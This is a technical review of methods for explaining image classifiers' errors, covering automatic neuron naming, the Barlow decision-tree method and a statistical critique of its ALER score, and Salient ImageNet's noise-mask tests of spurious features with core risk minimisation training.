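Adversarial training made the optimised images more informative, but didn't make the units noticeably easier to understand from photos. This partly supports the case for robust features. An analyst has more reason to use a robust network when they need a feature attack to tell a monkey's tail from its face than when they work mostly from photos.

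The comparison differs from Barlow in ways that could matter. Zimmermann and colleagues started their optimised images from noise and added a regulariser to make them varied, whereas a feature attack starts from a photo. The regulariser may have helped the standard network, so the gap could be wider for plain feature attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues also didn't show heatmaps, and they chose a layer at random before choosing a unit within it. A ResNet-50 has over a hundred eligible layers, so a sample of 84 units would on average include fewer than one neuron from the penultimate layer.

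Zimmermann and colleagues also found that accuracy fell steeply when they made the task harder, and almost to chance with optimised images. In the main experiment, the two new photos had nearly the most extreme activations in all of ImageNet. In the harder version, the high photo came from around the 99th percentile of activations, and the low one was correspondingly less extreme. They ran this version only on the standard ResNet-50 and on another trained on images and captions, so the robust network might have done better. But if it behaves similarly, a name that fits a neuron's six top photos could describe more ordinary ones poorly, and most photos in an error analysis are ordinary.

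In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar images look to people. It picks whichever new photo it rates as more similar to the strongly activating references. Its scores correlate with the human ones at 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for whole models, and it is efficient enough that they applied it to over 70 million units in 835 models.

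Their ranking, which uses photos as references, appears to place the robust ResNet-50 below the standard one. The average scores for all 835 models lie between about 0.80 and 0.91, so the difference can't be large, but it doesn't support the idea that robust units are easier to interpret from photos. It is also slightly surprising, because scores tended to fall as ImageNet accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.54), so the robust network's low accuracy would, if anything, have suggested a higher score.

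### Naming neurons automatically

Paying five people to describe every neuron is expensive, but vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can now write the descriptions. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers gave a model up to five examples that strongly activated a neuron and had it complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". Separately, they gave the model new examples, some that activated the neuron and some chosen at random, and had it identify which ones fitted the description.

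They scored each description with F1, which is high only if the description fits most of the activating examples and few of the others. In early results, adding heatmaps raised F1 by about 0.2. The neurons belonged to a vision-language model rather than an image classifier, but the gain is consistent with the crowd workers' preference for heatmaps.

This check is fairly lenient. For a dog-collar neuron, a description such as "an animal" might fit every activating example and few of the random ones, and so score well despite missing the collar. The activating examples also come from the top of the neuron's range, where descriptions fit best.

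Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used a more demanding standard. They wanted to know whether a description fits a neuron's activations across all images, so they estimated the correlation between the neuron's activation $a_i$ on each photo and a value $c_i$ for whether the photo contains what the description names:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

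Here, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each quantity over $N$ photos. A high correlation requires the neuron to activate on photos with the attribute and not on photos without it. Earlier studies that showed workers only the top photos, as the Barlow study did, could not detect a neuron that does not activate on most examples of what its name describes.

Having three people check every photo in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 per description. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this to 72 cents by mainly showing workers the photos that would most affect the correlation, and by combining the workers' answers statistically. They then tested five naming methods on 100 random neurons from the penultimate layer of a standard ResNet-50. The lower figure in each row uses only the workers' answers, and the higher one also uses an image-and-text model's estimate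 of whether the attribute is present.

| Method | How it chooses a name | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear Explanations | Picks the concept that best predicts the whole range of activations | 0.18–0.21 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations to words using CLIP, a model trained on images and captions | 0.15–0.18 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has language models describe the top photos | 0.16–0.17 |
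| INVERT | Picks the ImageNet class or broader category that best fits the activations | 0.13–0.16 |
| MAIA | Has a language-model agent inspect, generate and edit images | 0.12–0.13 |

These correlations are low. Even at 0.21, the name accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. A yes-or-no attribute could never account for all of it, and workers' mistakes lower the figures further. Still, an analyst who relied on one of these names to predict which photos activate the neuron would often be wrong.

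The language-model methods didn't beat the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because the language-model methods use only the top photos, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of the descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. On its first run, MAIA produced no description for about ten of the 100 neurons. The two methods used language models from 2024, and current ones are much more capable, but a model given only the top photos still has no information about the rest of the neuron's range.

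Crowd workers' yes-or-no answers were wrong about 13% of the time on five neurons with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard". That error rate matters a great deal for rare attributes. If 500 of the 50,000 validation photos contained a lizard and one worker checked each photo, the workers would correctly mark 435 lizard photos and wrongly mark 6,435 others, so about 94% of the marked photos would contain no lizard. Any method that relies on crowd workers to confirm an attribute photo by photo has to deal with these false positives.

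Neither evaluation included a robust network, so the scores may not carry over to one. The naming methods need only images and activations, so they would run unchanged on a robust ResNet-50. An analyst could also give the vision-language model feature attacks along with the photos, which might help it identify whether a neuron responds to a monkey's tail or its face. At Oikarinen and colleagues' prices, checking one description for each of 100 neurons in a robust network would cost $72 in worker fees.

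## How do named features locate a classifier's errors?

After learning that a neuron responds to buckles, an analyst still has to compare its activations with a record of which photos the classifier got wrong. The Barlow method compares the two using a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests that sorts photos into groups. Singla, Nushi and colleagues named the method after the perceptual psychologist Horace Barlow and based it on fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to trace a breakdown to the conditions behind it. They wanted short rules that an engineer could act on, such as that a traffic-light detector fails more often in rain and low light.

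### From a group of photos to a rule

The analyst starts by choosing a group of photos, usually in one of two ways. Label grouping takes every photo whose true label is, for example, "goldfish", so the errors are misses (goldfish that the classifier called something else). Prediction grouping takes every photo that the classifier called "goldfish", so the errors are false alarms. The analyst builds a separate tree for each group because the reasons for failure can vary widely between classes.

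For each photo, the analyst has 2,048 neural features from the robust network and a failure label $F$, which is 1 if the model under study got the photo wrong and 0 if it got it right. With so many features, it is hard to find good splits, so Barlow keeps only the 20 that have the most mutual information with failure:

$$I(F; R_j) = H(F) - H(F \mid R_j)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a group of photos with error rate $p$, $H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This is 1 bit when half the photos are misclassified and 0 when all or none are. Mutual information is the average drop in this uncertainty when the analyst learns the feature's value.

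A standard algorithm then builds the tree from these 20 features. At each step, it finds the feature and cutoff that reduce the entropy most, and splits the photos at that cutoff. Barlow allows at most three levels of splits, and so at most eight final groups, or leaves. Singla, Nushi and colleagues keep the trees this small because people can only hold a few conditions in mind at once.

Suppose the whole group has $N$ photos and $M$ errors, and leaf $l$ has $n_l$ photos and $e_l$ errors. Barlow uses three quantities:

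$$\text{ER}_l = \frac{e_l}{n_l}, \qquad \text{EC}_l = \frac{e_l}{M}, \qquad \text{BER} = \frac{M}{N}$$

These are the leaf's error rate, its error coverage (the share of the group's errors that fall in it) and the base error rate. Barlow reports a leaf as a failure mode if

$$\text{ER}_l > \text{BER} + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \text{EC}_l > \tau$$

The analyst sets both thresholds. Singla, Nushi and colleagues used $\delta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.2$ in their evaluation, so a leaf had to have an error rate at least ten percentage points above the base rate and contain more than a fifth of the errors. Without the coverage condition, a leaf with only three photos, all misclassified, would count as a failure mode.

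### The purse rule

The standard ResNet-50 mislabels 30.85% of ImageNet's training photos of purses. A decision tree with a single split divides these photos at 0.3641 on feature 1456, which Singla, Nushi and colleagues named "buckle". Photos below the cutoff have an error rate of 41.79% and account for 64.09% of these errors.

The leaf's errors make up 0.6409 × 0.3085 = 0.1977 of all purse photos. Since 41.79% of the leaf's photos are errors, the leaf must hold 0.1977 / 0.4179 = 47.3% of all purse photos. The other leaf has 52.7% of the photos and 35.91% of the errors, so its error rate is 0.3591 × 0.3085 / 0.527 = 21.0%. For a class of 1,300 photos, that means 257 errors among the 615 photos with little sign of a buckle, and 144 among the other 685.

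The classifier fails about twice as often on the first leaf, but the rule is a poor predictor of individual errors. The split reduces the entropy by about 4%, from 0.891 bits to 0.855. Most photos in both leaves are classified correctly, so the tree would predict no errors, and the usual scores for a decision tree, precision and recall, would both be zero.

Singla, Nushi and colleagues aim to describe failures, not predict them, so they score trees with the average leaf error rate (ALER), which weights each leaf's error rate by its error coverage:

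$$\text{ALER} = \sum_l \text{ER}_l \times \text{EC}_l$$

For purses, this is 0.4179 × 0.6409 + 0.2103 × 0.3591 = 0.3433. This means that the leaf containing a randomly chosen error has an average error rate of 34.33%. At least one leaf must have an error rate at least this high, since an average can't exceed all the values it averages. Each leaf's term in the sum, $\text{ER}_l \times \text{EC}_l$, is its importance value, which is 0.268 for the low-buckle leaf and 0.076 for the other.

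### Other rules for the same classifier

The table shows six of the rules that Singla, Nushi and colleagues list for the standard ResNet-50, all from trees with a single split. They published the error rate and coverage of each listed leaf, and the other two columns are calculated the same way as for purses.

| Group | Listed leaf | Share of photos in leaf | Error rate in leaf | Error rate in the rest | Errors covered |
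| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled "purse" | Low "buckle" | 47% | 42% | 21% | 64% |
| Labelled "tiger cat" | Low "face close up" | 25% | 88% | 37% | 45% |
| Labelled "hog" | Low "pinkish animal" | 38% | 68% | 12% | 78% |
| Labelled "baseball" | Low "baseball stitch pattern" | 34% | 30% | 0.5% | 97% |
| Labelled "maillot" | High "water" | 42% | 76% | 59% | 48% |
| Predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback" | Low "dog collar" | 30% | 32% | 16% | 46% |

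The baseball rule is the most striking because it picks out about a third of the photos, and these contain nearly all the errors. The hog rule also covers most of the errors, but it is harder to act on. ImageNet has a separate class for wild boars, so the classifier may be confusing dark, hairy hogs with boars. If so, "not pink" mostly describes the pigs that look like another class. Tiger cats have a similar problem because ImageNet also has a class for tabbies.

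The maillot rule is one of five examples at the front of the paper, but its error rate is only 9.72 points above the base rate, so it would fail the evaluation's ten-point threshold. It is also the only one of the 44 published rules in which the classifier makes more errors when the feature value is high. In the other 43, the classifier fails more often when something typical of the class is weak or absent.

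Comparing a leaf with the whole group, as Barlow does, understates the contrast because the group includes the leaf. The purse leaf is 11 points above the base rate but 21 points above the other purses. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which studies medical image classifiers, compares photos that have an attribute with those that don't.

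### False alarms and the dog collar

The ridgeback rule comes from a prediction group, which contains the images the classifier labelled Rhodesian ridgeback. The errors in this group are photos of something else, and the error rate is higher where the collar feature is low. If the classifier relied on collars to recognise ridgebacks, the opposite would be likely, because it would tend to mistake other dogs wearing collars for ridgebacks.

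Singla, Nushi and colleagues nevertheless present the collar as a spurious correlation and suggest adding photos of ridgebacks without collars to the training set. This might help a classifier that fails to recognise them, but the group contains no ridgebacks that this classifier missed, so the rule can't show whether it has that problem.

A simpler explanation is that collars may be more common in ImageNet's ridgeback photos than in photos of similar dogs. The published figures imply that the collar feature is above the cutoff for 74% of the real ridgebacks in the group and 54% of the false alarms. If collars are more common in ridgeback photos, a classifier that ignored them could produce the same rule, because a collar would be some evidence that the dog is a ridgeback. An engineer could find out whether the classifier uses the collar by looking at the label group for ridgebacks, or by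 editing the collar out of some photos and checking whether the predictions change.

### How often Barlow finds a failure mode

In a larger test, Singla, Nushi and colleagues built trees for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each tree, they checked whether the leaf with the highest importance value passed both thresholds. The table shows the share of classes for which it did.

| Model under study | Tree depth | Label groups | Prediction groups |
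| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 1 | 59.6% | 21.1% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 3 | 90.0% | 64.9% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 1 | 97.7% | 78.7% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 3 | 89.9% | 80.4% |

With three levels of splits, Barlow found a valid leaf for about nine in ten label groups, for both the standard and the robust model. It did worse on false alarms, especially the standard model's. For the robust model's label groups, deeper trees did slightly worse than shallow ones, probably because they spread the errors over more leaves, which sometimes left less than a fifth of them in the most important leaf.

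The fixed ten-point threshold favours the robust model because that model makes more errors. If the base error rate is 5%, a leaf needs three times that rate to pass, but if it is 40%, a rate one quarter higher is enough. Singla, Nushi and colleagues also compared groups with similar base error rates using ALER − BER, and the robust model still scored higher. They consider this intuitive because the features came from the robust model.

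Checking only the most important leaf can also make Barlow look worse than it is. Suppose a group of 1,000 photos has 100 errors, and a split isolates 100 photos with 24 errors. That leaf has an error rate of 24%, against a base rate of 10%, and covers 24% of the errors, so it passes both thresholds. Its importance, the product of its error rate and its coverage, is 0.058. The other leaf has an error rate of only 8.4% but covers 76% of the errors, so its importance is higher, at 0.064. The test would pick this second leaf and record a failure. In normal use, Barlow checks every leaf and would report the first one.

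### Any split can raise ALER

The comparisons based on ALER have a more basic problem, because a tree can't score below the base error rate, even if its features are meaningless. Writing ALER in terms of counts makes this easy to see:

$$\text{ALER} = \sum_l \frac{e_l}{n_l} \cdot \frac{e_l}{M} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_l \frac{e_l^2}{n_l}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $(\sum a_l b_l)^2 \le \sum a_l^2 \sum b_l^2$ for any two lists of numbers. Taking $a_l = e_l / \sqrt{n_l}$ and $b_l = \sqrt{n_l}$ gives

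$$M^2 = \left( \sum_l e_l \right)^2 \le \left( \sum_l \frac{e_l^2}{n_l} \right) N$$

and dividing both sides by $MN$ gives $\text{BER} \le \text{ALER}$. The two are equal only if every leaf has the same error rate. If an analyst split the purse photos by whether their file numbers were odd or even, ALER would almost certainly rise a little, because the errors would rarely divide in exact proportion to the photos.

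The same inequality applies inside a single leaf. If a leaf with $n$ photos and $e$ errors splits into two, then

$$\frac{e^2}{n} \le \frac{e_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{e_2^2}{n_2}$$

so a further split can never lower ALER. If the splitting continued until every photo had its own leaf, ALER would reach 1, the highest possible score, without the tree having found any general pattern. Barlow's limit of three levels prevents anything this extreme, but an extra level of splits will still tend to improve the score whether or not it finds anything real.

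A positive value of ALER − BER therefore needs a baseline. One option is to shuffle the failure labels among the photos, which removes their real connection with the features, and repeat the whole procedure many times. Another is to build the tree on some of the photos and compute its error rates on the rest. Singla, Nushi and colleagues do neither in their evaluation. They compare scores across models, groupings and depths, but they use the same photos to select the 20 features, set the cutoffs and measure the error rates.

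### How much could be chance?

If the division of photos into leaves has nothing to do with the errors, the average rise in ALER is

$$\frac{(K - 1)(1 - \text{BER})}{N - 1}$$

where $K$ is the number of leaves. For 1,300 purse photos, this is about 0.0005 with two leaves and 0.004 with eight. The actual buckle split raised ALER by 0.035.

However, this baseline is too low, because Barlow searches for the best split across 2,048 features, each with up to 1,299 possible cutoffs. Some of those splits will separate errors from correct answers fairly well by luck. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) built trees 1,000 times on generated data in which none of five variables had any connection with the outcome. A standard tree algorithm strongly favoured the variables with more possible cutoffs, since each extra cutoff was another chance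 to find a good-looking split. Barlow's features are all continuous, so the search shouldn't favour some of them much over others, but the best split will still look better than it really is.

A rough calculation for a class like "purse" suggests that the best split among 2,048 meaningless features would raise ALER by around 0.01. That is nearly a third of the rise for the buckle, so searching through many features could explain part of the result, but not all of it. The gap between 41.8% and 21.0% is about eight standard errors. Even if all 2.7 million possible splits count as separate tests, the probability of a gap this large by chance is about two in a billion. The same calculation gives a probability of about 1 in 200 for the weakest of the 44 published rules, which covers photos that the standard model called French bulldogs, assuming that its group also has around 1,300 photos.

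The thresholds also give the larger test some protection against chance results. In a class of 1,300 photos with a single split, the most important leaf can pass them only if the gap between the two leaves is around five standard errors. Chance should seldom produce a gap that large, so most of the valid leaves at depth 1 are probably real associations. The results at depth 3 are less certain because the tree makes up to seven choices of feature and cutoff. For the standard model's label groups, the share of classes with a valid leaf rises from 59.6% at depth 1 to 90.0% at depth 3, but we can't tell how much of that increase is real without one of the missing comparisons.

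Suitable methods already existed. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presented Slice Finder, which can also fit a decision tree around a model's errors. It tests whether the loss in each group is significantly higher than in the rest of the data and whether the difference is large enough to matter. It also limits false discoveries across the search, because even eight tests at the usual 5% level have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using conformal trees* (Smith, Holder and colleagues, 2023) describes Barlow's use of ALER and adds a confidence interval for each node of the tree.

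Using separate data is simpler. Statisticians call a tree "honest" if one sample determines its splits and another supplies the estimates within its leaves, as *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2015) proposed for estimating treatment effects. If all the data serves both purposes, *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) still calls the estimates "adaptive". Barlow's error rates are adaptive. There are enough purse photos to split in half for an honest version, since a gap as large as the buckle's would still be nearly six standard errors in 650 photos.

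Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, described photos with tags such as "black" and "snowing" instead of neural features. To find failure modes, they looked for combinations of tags that went with a large drop in accuracy. They then measured the model's accuracy on unseen photos with the same tags. The drops largely carried over, and did so more reliably when the search had required a bigger drop and more matching photos.

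Singla, Nushi and colleagues ran Barlow on ImageNet's training set because it has far more photos per class than the validation set. But the standard ResNet-50 had trained on those photos with their correct labels, so its remaining errors are ones it couldn't learn to avoid. These may include more mislabelled or ambiguous photos than its errors on new images would. Holding back half of the training photos to test the rules wouldn't solve this. The validation set's 50 photos per class are too few to confirm the buckle rule alone, because the expected gap would be only about 1.6 standard errors. But averaging over all 1,000 classes would show whether Barlow's rules generally apply to new photos.

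### Spurious and overemphasised features

Even if a rule holds for new photos, an engineer has to decide what to do about it. Singla, Nushi and colleagues distinguish two types of failure. In the first, the feature is spurious, meaning it has no causal connection to the object. In their example, a classifier that needs food to recognise a plate will miss empty plates. In the second, the feature has a causal connection to the class, but the classifier gives it too much weight and neglects other relevant features. Markings on a syringe are an example.

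The suggested repair for a spurious background is to add training photos with more varied backgrounds, such as monasteries without greenery. For an overemphasised feature, it is to mask that feature in some training photos so that the classifier has to learn from the rest of the object.

Barlow can't tell the two types apart, so a person has to judge, which can be difficult. Singla, Nushi and colleagues give the buckle as an example of an overemphasised feature, which they define as causally related to the class, but later in the paper they describe it as correlated and not causal. Both descriptions are understandable, because many purses have a buckle but a purse doesn't need one. Singla and Feizi's later definition of a core attribute doesn't settle the matter either, since they require the attribute to always be part of the object's definition, and a buckle isn't.

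The distinction also assumes that the classifier uses the feature, which the rule doesn't establish. Purses without buckles may be harder to recognise for another reason, such as more of them being soft cloth bags. If so, masking buckles in the training photos might not reduce the classifier's errors. A more direct test would be to remove the buckle from photos that the classifier gets right, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many predictions change.

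The tree also doesn't flag photos that a classifier labels correctly for a bad reason, because they count as successes.

Singla, Nushi and colleagues suggest their repairs without testing them. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) later tested a related approach. They searched a large pool of web images for ones resembling a classifier's failures, then used those images to improve the classifier. They report that this can fix failures shared by 20 ImageNet classifiers, including some on frying pans and toy poodles. The method finds images by visual similarity, without needing to identify the attribute that caused the failure. Its success therefore supports collecting more data of the right kind, but doesn't confirm explanations like the one about buckles.

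### From a rule to a correct description

Fourteen practitioners described Barlow's features for Singla, Nushi and colleagues. Nine had more than five years' experience in machine learning, and ten managed the task for both of their groups. But each person's first group was chosen because it was easy to describe, so the study probably overstates how well they would do on an arbitrary class. The robust model's error rate also varied widely among the easy groups, from 77.15% for photos labelled "tiger cat" to 6.69% for "steam locomotive".

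Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, point out that nobody checked whether the practitioners' descriptions were correct. The study also didn't compare Barlow with any other method. Barlow measured the error rate for purse photos in which feature 1456 is below 0.3641. A practitioner might look at the purse photos and conclude that the classifier fails on purses without buckles, but the photos below the cutoff may not be the ones without buckles. About half of the purse photos fall below the cutoff, while the name "buckle" comes from the few that activate the feature most.

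Johnson and colleagues did run this check, on two other methods, Domino and PlaneSpot. Both group a model's errors by clustering photos with similar representations. Fifteen participants looked at 40 groups of photos and wrote down where they thought an object detector was failing. The researchers then found up to 40 new photos that matched each description and compared the detector's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the object in general.

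The participants were more likely to be right with Domino or PlaneSpot than with a random selection of the detector's errors, but they were still sometimes wrong. Different people often drew different conclusions from the same group. A description that fitted more of the photos in a group was no more likely to be correct, so an engineer can't judge a description by how well it seems to fit the examples. For instance, a detector might miss stop signs in 20 snowy photos but still detect them in other snowy photos just as well as in photos without snow.

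Researchers can avoid relying on people's descriptions by testing a method on data where they already know which groups cause errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) does this by measuring how many of the photos in each discovered group belong to the same known group. But, as Johnson and colleagues note, such tests only show whether a method can find problems that someone has already identified. Checking Barlow's purse rule directly would take fairly little work. Someone would need to sort a few hundred new purse photos by whether a buckle is visible and compare the classifier's error rates on the two sets.

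## How are right answers for wrong reasons found?

Suppose a classifier gets every photo of a duck right, but only because it looks for water. Barlow would report no failure mode, because it would have no errors to group. Even if the classifier made a few errors on ducks, they might have nothing to do with water. Singla and Feizi raised this objection to Barlow and proposed choosing features without using errors. They used the method to build Salient ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photos with maps of which regions belong to the object and which don't.

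### Choosing features by what they add to a score

The features again come from the robust ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3. For each class $i$, Singla and Feizi take the training photos that this network assigns to the class and average each neuron's activation over them. They then multiply that average, $\bar{R}_j(i)$, by the weight that connects the neuron to the class:

$$\text{IV}_{ij} = w_{ij} \, \bar{R}_j(i)$$

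This is the neuron's feature importance. A class score is a weighted sum, so the importances of all 2,048 neurons plus the constant $b_i$ add up to the average score for the class on those photos. Singla and Feizi keep the five most important neurons for each class. This stage does not use the classifier under study.

High importance doesn't guarantee that a neuron helps tell classes apart. A neuron that added 2 to all 1,000 class scores would rank high for every class but could never change the predicted label.

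Five crowd workers then judged each pair of class and neuron. They saw the five photos that activated the neuron most, with heatmaps and feature attacks, next to a definition of the class and three example photos. They decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as core for that class if at least three workers chose the main object, and as spurious if at least three chose one of the other answers. The workers' written reasons contain "highlighted" (for the heatmaps) more than 1,200 times and "amplified" (for the feature attacks) only 29 times. The instructions encouraged this by telling workers to use the feature attacks only when a heatmap was unclear.

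The study covered five features for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 class-feature pairs. Workers judged the feature spurious in 160 of these pairs, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five were spurious. The proportions may not hold for ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi picked the classes on which a standard and a robust ResNet-50 had done best and worst. Spurious features were also more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, so there are probably more below the top five.

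Each label rests on five photos, so Singla and Feizi checked whether it held for more photos. For each spurious feature, they took the 65 training photos in the class that activated the feature most, about 5% of the class. Workers compared the heatmaps of the top five of these photos with those of the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers said that both sets focused on the same attribute.

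*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious, across 357 classes. The check was harder to pass than before, because it covered the top 260 photos for each pair (20% of the class) and required at least four of the five workers to agree. Spurious features passed less often than core ones (86.83% versus 96.48%), perhaps because backgrounds vary more than objects do.

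### Adding noise to part of a photo

These labels show what the robust network's neurons respond to. To find out whether another classifier relies on the same attributes, Singla and Feizi damage the relevant part of a photo and count how many answers change. The heatmap decides which pixels to damage:

$$x' = x + \sigma (z \odot m)$$

Here $m$ is the heatmap used as a mask, with values from 0 to 1, $z$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The photo gets the full noise where the mask is near 1 and almost none where it is near 0. In most tests $\sigma$ is 0.25, which moves a pixel value by about 64 steps on the 0-to-255 scale where the mask is 1. The photo looks grainy there, but people can still see what it shows.

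A photo may have several spurious masks, in which case Singla and Feizi combine them by taking the highest value at each pixel. They do the same with core masks. They then define two measures, each named after the part of the photo that stays clean:

- Core accuracy is the share of photos that the classifier labels correctly after noise on the spurious regions.
- Spurious accuracy is the share it labels correctly after noise on the core regions.

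A classifier that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

The class "drake" (a male duck) gave the opposite result. A standard ResNet-50 labels 95.4% of the drake photos correctly. The table shows the results when Singla and Feizi added noise to one feature at a time, using the 65 photos for each feature. The last two columns show the results of adding more noise to the core regions.

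| Neuron | Workers' label | Points lost at $\sigma = 0.25$ | Average length of the change | Points lost with more noise | Average length of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 341 | Spurious | 46.2 | 55.2 | | |
| 925 | Spurious | 41.5 | 47.5 | | |
| 1339 | Core | 4.6 | 32.9 | 16.9 | 54.7 |
| 1113 | Core | 1.5 | 36.6 | 16.9 | 60.4 |
| 736 | Core | 0.0 | 28.9 | 7.7 | 55.6 |

At the same noise setting, damaging a spurious region such as the water lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points (27 of 65 photos), while damaging a core region such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6 points (three photos). Singla and Feizi conclude that the classifier recognises drakes mostly by spurious features, even though its accuracy on drakes is excellent.

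Of the 93 affected classes, 34 had a gap of at least 20 points between some spurious feature and some core feature. This count makes the problem look somewhat more common than it is, because it compares a class's most sensitive spurious feature with its least sensitive core feature. Two features of the same kind can also differ a lot.

Averaged over classes, four standard models (ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7) lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions, at every noise level. Singla and Feizi infer that none of the models treats the two kinds of region very differently. They don't find this surprising, since ordinary training includes no information about which part of a photo is the object.

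### What else could cause the drops?

In the drake test, the spurious masks covered more of the photo than the core masks, so noise on the spurious regions made a larger total change. Singla and Feizi corrected for this by increasing the noise on core regions until the total changes were similar in size, as in the last two columns of the table. The drake result still holds, since noise on the core regions lowered accuracy by no more than 16.9 points.

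Singla and Feizi published figures for 15 of the 34 classes and report similar trends after the adjustment. The spurious feature still matters more in 11 of the 15, but the order reverses in the other four. For house finches, the loss from noise on the core region rises from 3.1 points to 60.0, compared with 24.6 for the spurious region. For bulbuls, the two losses differ by a single photo. Matching the lengths isn't entirely fair either, because it concentrates the same total noise in a smaller area, making each pixel there noisier.

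The masks are also blurry because they come from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so a mask for the water around a duck will usually spill onto the duck. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that a mask may not cover its attribute exactly. They reply that noise leaves the content of the photo visible, so an inaccurate mask does less harm than it would if they painted the region black. This helps, but some of the accuracy lost when noise is added to the water may still come from noise on the duck. The masks cover only the spurious features that the workers found, so Singla and Feizi call their definition of core accuracy incomplete.

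Classifiers rarely train on photos with one grainy patch, so the patch might mislead them even if they never used what it covers. Singla and Feizi chose noise rather than black patches partly because of this worry, and they point out that real cameras produce noise too. A useful control would be to add the same amount of noise to a part of the photo that none of the top features covers.

A heatmap can only mark attributes that have a location in the image. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss signals such as a person's gender or race.

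### A second version of the noise test

Singla and colleagues found further faults in the first version. It measured core accuracy on photos with a spurious mask and spurious accuracy on photos with a core mask, so the two figures came from different photos and mostly different classes. It also depended on spurious masks, which were less reliable than core masks, and the two kinds could overlap.

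Their version uses the same photos for both measures and needs only the core masks. They enlarge each core mask by up to 30 pixels in every direction, since the original often missed part of the object, and count everything outside it as non-core. They also adjust for the fact that some classifiers tolerate noise better than others. If $a_C$ is core accuracy, $a_S$ is spurious accuracy and $\bar{a}$ is the average of the two, then the relative core sensitivity is

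$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2 \min(\bar{a}, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

The denominator is the largest gap that two accuracies with that average can have. A standard ResNet-50 has a core accuracy of 84.5% and a spurious accuracy of 57.6%, which average 71.0%, so the largest possible gap is 57.9 points. The actual gap is 26.9 points, so the relative core sensitivity is 26.9/57.9, or 0.46.

These results differ from those of the first test. The ResNet-50 lost 7.8 points with noise outside the object and 34.6 with noise on it. Wide ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4 also lost more from noise on the object, and they lost nothing from noise outside it. The earlier finding that standard models treat the two kinds of region alike therefore depended heavily on the choice of masks and photos.

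The new masks may make the opposite error and include too much background. Thirty pixels is about the width of one heatmap cell, so the water right next to a duck now counts as part of the duck. Both versions also use photos from ImageNet's training set, which the classifiers were trained on with the correct labels.

Singla and colleagues tested 42 models. Relative core sensitivity averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks such as ResNets and 0.23 for vision transformers, which divide a photo into patches and learn how the patches relate. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, so robust networks apparently rely on the surroundings a little more than standard ones do. Ordinary accuracy reflected little of this; EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were within 0.4 points of each other on clean photos but 9.2 points apart in core accuracy.

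In a separate analysis without noise, Singla and colleagues studied 324 classes with both core and spurious features. For each class, they compared photos that the robust ResNet-50 had wrongly assigned to it with photos it had correctly assigned to it. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned photos had higher spurious activations and lower core ones, as we would expect if the spurious features had caused the errors. For example, the network labeled one photo of a fireboat "airship", apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes, the pattern was reversed. Spurious features can also help the network classify a photo correctly, as when most of a matchstick is out of the frame but the flame is visible.

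### Training a network to use the object

With masks for over a million photos, Singla and colleagues could train networks as well as test them. In core risk minimisation, the network has to label photos correctly despite noise outside the core mask $c$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, c, y)} \, \mathbb{E}_z \left[ \mathcal{L}_\theta\left( x + z \odot (1 - c), \, y \right) \right]$$

If a photo has no known core mask, $c$ is set to 1 everywhere, so the noise disappears and the formula becomes ordinary training. The network can then still use the flame when the matchstick isn't visible.

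Two approximations were tried on a ResNet-50. One adds noise outside the core mask in a random half of the training batches. The other, saliency regularisation, adds no noise but penalises the network if small changes outside the mask would affect the loss. The results are averages over four runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% |
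| Noise | 73.74% | 59.23% | 11.49% |
| Saliency regularisation | 75.06% | 54.37% | 12.37% |
| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% |

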